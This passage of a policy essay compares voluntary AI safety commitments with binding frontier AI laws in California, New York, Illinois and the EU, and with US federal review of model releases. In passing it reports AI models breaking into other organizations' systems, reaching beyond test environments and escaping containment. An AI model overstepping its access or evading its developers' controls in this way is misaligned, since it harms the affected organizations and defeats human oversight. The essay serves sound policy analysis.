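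If five rivals would each pay $400 million under the new law, the breach also costs each of them $10 million on average. The company that skips the test gains $5 million overall, while its rivals lose a combined $50 million. An industry can therefore have good reason to want a voluntary baseline even though each member has a reason to break it.

Reputation works poorly when outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this damage shrank after the industry adopted a joint safety programme. That gives companies a reason to set up such a programme, but it may reassure investors even if it doesn't make the members safer.

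Insurers and large customers can be more demanding because they can ask for evidence before signing a contract. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects and grades plants, and the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how executives came to press one another to improve, since another accident anywhere could ruin them all. But years of bad reports from the institute on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania changed little until the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had slept on duty.

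AI has no comparable insurer yet. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Insurers that exclude these claims have no reason to set conditions for covering them. Governments can set conditions as customers, but they sometimes want weaker limits. In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to drop Anthropic because the company wouldn't allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

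Lawsuits can also make it expensive for a company to break a promise. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union's strict product liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. OpenAI faces a class action in California over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

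There is better evidence that the threat of law changes how companies behave. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compared toxic releases across American states and found that they fell more where more people belonged to environmental groups, which gave companies more reason to expect strict rules.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies feared that many new laws would follow. In 1989 their American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme with codes of management practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Every member had to take part, but members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

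King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic release reports that American law requires from factories. Their data covered more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, including those of chemical companies outside the association. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, so a plant counted as improving only if it became cleaner relative to similar plants.

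Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members. Because pollution was falling across the industry, the association could still truthfully advertise its members' progress. King and Lenox concluded that dirty companies could join for the reputation and do little, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

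Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and got a less favorable result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%.

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The difference may be because accidents make the news and people blame a particular company for them, while few people notice slightly higher emissions. If AI developers respond in the same way, voluntary commitments will do more to prevent embarrassing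 incidents than to reduce dangers that stay hidden until a catastrophe.

The association later required independent certification. Both 2013 studies use data from before that change, when members largely checked their own compliance.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

AI companies made their first major set of joint commitments on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight of them at the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to develop ways for people to recognize AI-generated content. Many of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same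 subjects took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and kept quiet about it, and publishing every detail would help thieves. But neither the public nor a rival deciding whether to spend more on its own security can tell that company from one that did nothing.

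The next set of commitments was more specific. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies (later twenty) promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France, so the commitments covered companies in several countries without a treaty.

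The Seoul commitments are probably the most productive voluntary baseline so far. Most of the leading Western developers now have a written framework, and lawmakers have based legal duties on these frameworks. But each company decided for itself what level of risk was intolerable, and nobody had the authority to reject a level as too high.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the third set on 29 September 2026. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. In an order signed the same day, he told federal agencies to use it, so the title doesn't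 mean that the accord covers only systems beyond human ability.

The document has one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Companies that train and deploy frontier models accept four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
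2. An internal team with real authority checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

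Early accounts of the event left some doubt about who had signed, partly because Trump spoke of a large group. The signatories were Trump, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) gives the same list. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended but didn't sign. No one signed for Amazon or Microsoft, which both made the 2023 and 2024 commitments, or for any company outside the United States.

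| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6, all American |
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect weights, help people identify AI content | Publish a framework with limits on risk, and stop if a model can't stay within them | Internal controls, an internal check, an outside evaluator and a board committee |
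| Publication | Reports on what models can and can't do | The framework, with some details withheld | None required |
| Limit on risk | None | Each company sets its own | None |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

The accord goes further than some laws on outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York removed that requirement from their bills, yet six companies accepted it here in a single day, probably more easily because the accord has no penalty. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore satisfy the third layer by hiring a friendly evaluator and never releasing the report.

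#### The case for signing now

Supporters can argue that even a weak accord is better than waiting for an international agreement. An effective international agreement would probably need both the United States and China, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the idea at about the time he announced the accord. Six American companies, by contrast, could start hiring evaluators and setting up board committees immediately. Since they include most of the leading frontier developers, their practices matter even if no other country joins.

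This is a good reason to sign the accord, but it doesn't justify stopping there. Congress could require the same four layers from American companies without China's agreement, so the alternative to the accord is a domestic law. Efforts to pass one had also stalled. Duball writes that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change and an "elusive" consensus had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject.

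Trump also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. The argument has some merit, since the companies employ many of the people who understand the models best. But the accord depends on outside evaluators, so its signatories must think some outsiders can inspect them.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step". He adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start. Sacks treated it as more of an achievement, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports.

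#### The criticism of a moral promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He mentioned a committee that might oversee the industry but did not say who would sit on it or whether companies would have to obey it. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) collected early criticism of industry self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race among developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

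On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had staff who noticed the problem but no one who could make the executives listen. The accord's board committee is meant to fill that gap, but it will work only if directors are willing to delay a product that their chief executive wants to release.

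The promise may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and a company that advertises controls it doesn't have may be deceiving them. Duball notes, however, that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Investors can also sue over false statements in a share offering. But in either case somebody has to discover the falsehood first, and a promise as general as "robust" controls is hard to prove false.

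The regular meetings create a different legal problem. Rival companies that agree on how fast to develop a product can break antitrust law. Amodei had asked for an exemption so that companies could discuss slowing down. Sacks objected that safety is a company's basic duty and not something to trade for legal favours, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his Bloomberg interview. He supported standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors have no ties to the companies. The accord requires an independent evaluator but doesn't define independence.

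Another voluntary text, the ten Dumfries House Principles, followed within ten weeks. The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, and their signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. LaCasse reported them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured compliance.

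### How good the frameworks are

The Seoul commitments have existed long enough to judge. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who in the company is responsible.

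The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company put a number on the risk it would tolerate, stated a level of capability at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for dangers nobody had thought of. The lack of pause thresholds is serious because the Seoul commitments were supposed to establish when a company would stop.

These scores measure how adequate a framework is, not whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with SaferAI, a French group that wants stricter risk management, chose the scale. A nuclear operator knows far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about how a new AI model might fail, so a developer can reasonably object that nuclear methods require numbers it can't produce.

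A company that adopted the best practice from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 52%. Even the leading company could therefore gain 17 percentage points by copying what its competitors have already agreed to do. Companies can't easily call those practices impossible. A trade group or regulator looking for a common minimum could start with these practices, although they may be harder to combine than to adopt one at a time.

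The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators, some of them drawn from companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

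The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it isn't neutral. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away would give those plans less weight. The companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both assessments, which suggests that the differences among companies are real, whatever one thinks of the standard.

### Promises changed and promises broken

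Neither assessment mainly checks whether companies kept their promises. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and publicizes promises it believes they have broken. In May 2025 it pointed out that Musk's company xAI had missed its own deadline. xAI had published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August.

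The group's dispute with OpenAI in February 2026, reported by Fortune, is more revealing because it concerned what OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in cyber security. The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under a purely voluntary baseline, the company that wrote the promise also decides what it means. A California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the ambiguity could matter in court.

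Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 but published a safety report only weeks later. In August, sixty British members of Parliament accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outsiders, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the model. The signatories agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could defend their reading.

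Companies can also avoid a breach by changing the promise. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce it. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

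Kaplan's explanation closely fits the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic had promised to accept a disadvantage that its rivals could refuse, and it withdrew the promise as the disadvantage became real. A framework written in 2023 may need different tests by 2026, so a revision isn't always a retreat. But customers and governments that relied on the original promise had no say in the revision.

The most measurable broken promise was OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to that share. By then the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

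Companies sometimes accept large costs without a legal order. TechSpot reported that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after one escaped containment. But the pause came after the escape and during a public scandal, when q in the formula was already close to 1, so it is weaker evidence of what a company will do about a danger that only its own staff can see.

### The case for private standards

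Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that private voluntary standards outperform regulation. Parts of the AI record support this argument. The companies in Seoul agreed on frameworks more than a year before California required them, and their agreement covered companies in China and the Gulf that American law could not. Companies can also revise a private standard within weeks when a test becomes obsolete, while legislators may take years to update a law or never return to it.

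The success of the Internet's private technical standards, though impressive, is little evidence that voluntary safety standards will hold. Engineers developed the Internet's standards in open groups, and companies around the world adopted them though no government forced them to. A company that ignores these standards mostly hurts itself, because its equipment can't communicate with anyone else's. Safety tests don't create the same incentive, since a company that skips one still has a working product and gets it to market sooner.

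The nuclear institute is a closer and more encouraging comparison, because it deals with safety and companies take its grades seriously. Those companies also face a regulator that can close a plant and an insurer that requires membership. King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which had no such penalties, and found that it did not reduce pollution. The AI accord currently looks more like early Responsible Care, since the companies choose their own evaluators and the president opposes legislation.

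Defenders of private standards can fairly answer much of the evidence. Low framework scores don't show that regulation would have produced better frameworks, because nobody has scored a similar group of developers that governments regulated from the start. Even King and Lenox compared members of a private programme with non-members under the same laws, so their study doesn't show whether private standards work better than public ones. New Zealand's building code also shows that a public standard can fail badly when compliance checks are weak.

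The record does contradict the stronger claim that companies will keep expensive safety promises without outside pressure. Some companies now want that pressure. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) asks governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models as well as its own, so it may lose less from such a rule than a developer that depends on one new model. Its proposal also keeps a large role for private standards, with governments building on companies' existing practices but retaining authority over what the law requires.

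## Binding baselines now in force for AI

Most binding rules for frontier developers turn the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. Each developer must write and publish its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. California's law, SB 53, has worked this way since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. In the European Union, developers must also reduce severe risks, regardless of what they commit to in their frameworks. The US Congress has passed no such law, but in 2026 the federal government held back two companies' models without publishing any criteria.

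### What the law adds to a company's promise

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside evaluators and the dangers of using a model inside the company. If the company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

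Unlike a voluntary promise, this bars a company from putting off its framework indefinitely or making false statements about whether it is following the framework, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A court, not the company, can now settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. But only the attorney general can bring such a case, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain but not sue.

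Meeting these requirements doesn't make a framework adequate, because the company has to explain its capability thresholds but the law doesn't limit how high they may be.

The penalty may even discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one company promises eight weeks of testing and does seven, while another promises to "test as appropriate" and does one. The first has broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less, or more vaguely. New York's law guards against this a little by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Publishing the frameworks also helps, because customers and journalists can see which ones are vague.

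A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. A rule like this would have required it to explain the change but wouldn't have prevented it. California's legislators seem to have understood the limits of their law, because they wrote in its preamble that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law doesn't require due care.

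### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
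|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
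| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

All three laws use California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning, and call a developer large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can't easily tell which models qualify. CSIS notes that the three models Epoch AI placed above the compute threshold in May 2026 all came from OpenAI and xAI. These were estimates, however, and other developers may know that they have crossed the threshold.

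Only large developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clauses that set fines for breaking these rules cover only large developers. A start-up with a very powerful model would therefore have to report an incident but would face no fine under these clauses for failing to do so.

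#### What counts as an incident

Incident reporting is one of the easiest duties for the different camps to accept, but these laws cover fewer incidents than one might expect from their deadlines. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must report deception by a model that is trying to get around its developer's controls only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

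A spy could therefore steal the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, if nobody was hurt. A developer might also not have to report that its model broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in 2026, even though near misses like these would give a regulator the earliest warning.

The public will learn little from individual reports, because all three laws exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. Each state will instead publish an annual summary without company names. California's is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Until then, the clearest public sign of enforcement would be a lawsuit by an attorney general.

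Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential too. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggested that prompt disclosure of internal capabilities could help rivals restrain themselves, but this works only if the rivals can see the disclosures.

#### Whether the penalties are large enough

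A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. In the earlier example, a company would save $20 million by skipping a promised test and lose $30 million if anyone found out. With a 50% chance of discovery, its expected loss is $15 million. The fine raises this to $15.5 million, still less than the $20 million it saves, so the company still skips the test.

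The law could have a larger effect by making discovery more likely. California and Illinois protect employees who work on severe risks when they report violations, and companies must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. If these rules raised the chance of discovery to 70%, the expected loss would be 0.7 × $31 million, or $21.7 million, and the company would run the test. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from their law, which on these numbers weakens deterrence more than a small fine does.

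Total fines could also be higher than they look. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws don't clearly limit how many violations can be counted against a company in one day. The total would depend heavily on whether a court treated a month without a required safeguard as one violation or thirty.

#### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual outside audit as a significant step beyond what the other two states require. The auditor gets unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit requirement is much more demanding than the White House accord.

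But the audit mainly covers compliance. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially followed the law and assesses its internal controls. A company with an unreasonably high danger threshold could pass if it followed its own procedures. A draft bill in Congress would also have auditors judge adequacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate there unless they file ownership details and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Neither law provides for the regulator to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement only partly resembles a licence.

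### SB 1047 and the price of agreement

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than the state's current law, SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September and then asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and SB 53 followed their recommendations. Staff of the California State Assembly (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

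| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No such duty |
| Duties for developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors | Duties for developers only |
| Cluster operators must check who their customers are | No such duty |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
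| Covered harms include $500 million in damage and grave harm to public safety | Property damage must exceed $1 billion |
| Whistleblower protection extends to some contractors | Special protection covers only employees who deal with severe risks |

Newsom argued in his veto message that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller models could prove just as dangerous. SB 53 didn't fix this, and legislators dropped a clause that would have had the attorney general propose a law if smaller developers became dangerous.

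The burden on developers did change, and CSIS reports that SB 1047 had met significant opposition from industry. This suggests that the burden mattered more to the bill's fate than the gap Newsom identified. A single veto isn't enough evidence to establish that, and the experts Newsom appointed may have persuaded him.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got a similar result without a veto. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to change it. When she signed, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, replaced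 the original text with one modelled closely on California's.

Illinois legislators negotiated amendments before the vote that met concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and a campaign group called Secure AI, the Daily Herald reported. They clarified who could act as an auditor, protected companies' confidential information, delayed the main duties by a year and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

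None of the three states needed consensus, since AI companies had no formal veto and no state had to wait for another. In California, though, a legislative majority wasn't enough, because the bill also had to satisfy the governor. The law that passed there, SB 53, was close to what leading companies already did. Its preamble notes that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and it justifies the law by the inconsistency of their reporting.

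For those companies, the law mostly makes it harder to abandon what they already do. It could change more at companies that had done less. Other states were also not limited to what industry would accept in California. New York and Illinois revived SB 1047's 72-hour deadline, and Illinois kept mandatory outside audits after California had dropped them.

### The European Union's law and its voluntary code

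The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Every company that supplies such a model trained with at least roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a company must also evaluate its model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can extend the second set of duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous. Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 seemed to call for this power, which California's attorney general still lacks.

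The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The duties are broadly worded, so a company told to "mitigate" a risk can't tell from the Act which tests to run or how much risk may remain. European lawmakers left those details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025.

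Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act. A company that signs can use the code's measures to show that it complies, while one that doesn't must show that it complies in some other adequate way. New Zealand's building code failed partly because officials couldn't judge such alternatives, so the AI Office needs enough expertise to assess the methods of companies that don't sign.

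The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list. The AI Act still applies to a company that has not signed the code if it sells a covered model in Europe, which is the main difference between this arrangement and the Seoul commitments.

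The code is stricter than American state law in several respects. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified experts. CSIS describes a heated dispute over this requirement. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the drafting of the code's measures for reducing risk, argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The first exception could cover many models if companies interpret "similar" broadly.

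Reporting deadlines under the code depend on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Some of these deadlines are longer than New York's 72 hours, but the code covers far more incidents. A company might have to report the theft of a model's weights, for example, even if nobody was injured.

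A signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can reject that judgment because the law requires the company to reduce the risk, not merely to follow a framework. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order safeguards and, if necessary, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

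These powers make adequacy enforceable in a way that the state laws don't, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. A company and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and the strength of the duty will depend on how willing the office is to overrule companies that know their models better than it does.

California's SB 1047 was stricter than the European law in some ways. CSIS notes that European negotiators never considered the bill's shutdown requirement or its duties for computing operators, and that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

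### Federal control without a published standard

The American states published requirements but gave themselves no power to stop a release. In 2026 the federal government did roughly the reverse.

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, saying it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of its National Economic Council, said that models might be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Meanwhile, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their unreleased models. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

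President Trump's executive order of 2 June was voluntary for developers. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that it told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, then design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

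On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version of it that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described a chaotic ban on use by foreigners, but Americans also lost access until the models became available again on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a wider launch about two weeks later.

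The agencies finished their framework on 1 August but didn't publish it. A month later, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

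#### Licensing in practice

Technology policy specialist Adam Conner argued that this amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after the government had removed a competitor's models from the market, which made the request hard to refuse. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

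The Center for American Progress leans left and opposes the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme de facto involuntary licensing. OpenAI might have accepted a limited release anyway, since it already let the government test its models. But a company that sees a rival's product disappear has good reason to treat the next request as an order.

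The government's actions can be defended, because Mythos posed a new kind of danger and writing a public rule takes time. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Keeping the benchmark classified also prevents developers from training a model to pass it, and publishing it might help attackers.

But critics doubt that the June order rested on any test. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary and suggests it had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI. A Harvard Law Review essay also questions the order's legal basis. Export law controls listed items, and the Commerce Department had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the list.

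#### Why a secret test is not a baseline

A developer can't deliberately meet or exceed a requirement it hasn't seen. It can't tell how much testing to plan or which safeguards to build, and it may hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Companies inside the framework may know more than the public, which would help them plan, but a new competitor would still have to guess.

Secrecy also removes the assurance of equal treatment that makes a common minimum attractive to rivals. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can check that the other would face the same delay for a similar model, and each may suspect the government of favouring the other. Conner raises the possibility that a president could block one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders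 would have no published rule to check such decisions against.

The government could classify its hacking exercises and still publish the standard: which models must take them, what result would delay a release, how long the delay could last and how a company could appeal. Conner wants Congress to provide something close to this, with a temporary power to restrict a model, mandatory disclosure and court review.

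## Whether others may demand more than the baseline

If Congress sets a standard for frontier AI, it also has to decide what happens to the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Members of Congress drafted several such standards in 2026 and disagreed more and more openly about whether states could impose stricter requirements.

### One audit under two kinds of preemption

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Suppose Congress passes a law that makes every developer publish a safety framework but doesn't require audits.

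Under floor preemption, federal law displaces only weaker state rules. Illinois can still require its audit, so a developer must publish a framework under federal law and hire an auditor under Illinois law. Under ceiling preemption, federal law also displaces stricter state rules, so Illinois can no longer require the audit. The developer may still hire an auditor voluntarily, because a ceiling restricts only what other authorities can demand.

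Congress might also say nothing about state law. Courts would then ask whether a developer can obey both laws and whether the state's rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. They would probably uphold the Illinois audit requirement, but nobody would be sure until a court ruled.

The scope of a ceiling can matter more than its strictness. A ceiling on rules about safety frameworks might not affect the audit requirement, which could count as a separate subject, but a ceiling on all rules about AI development would remove it even though federal law put nothing in its place.

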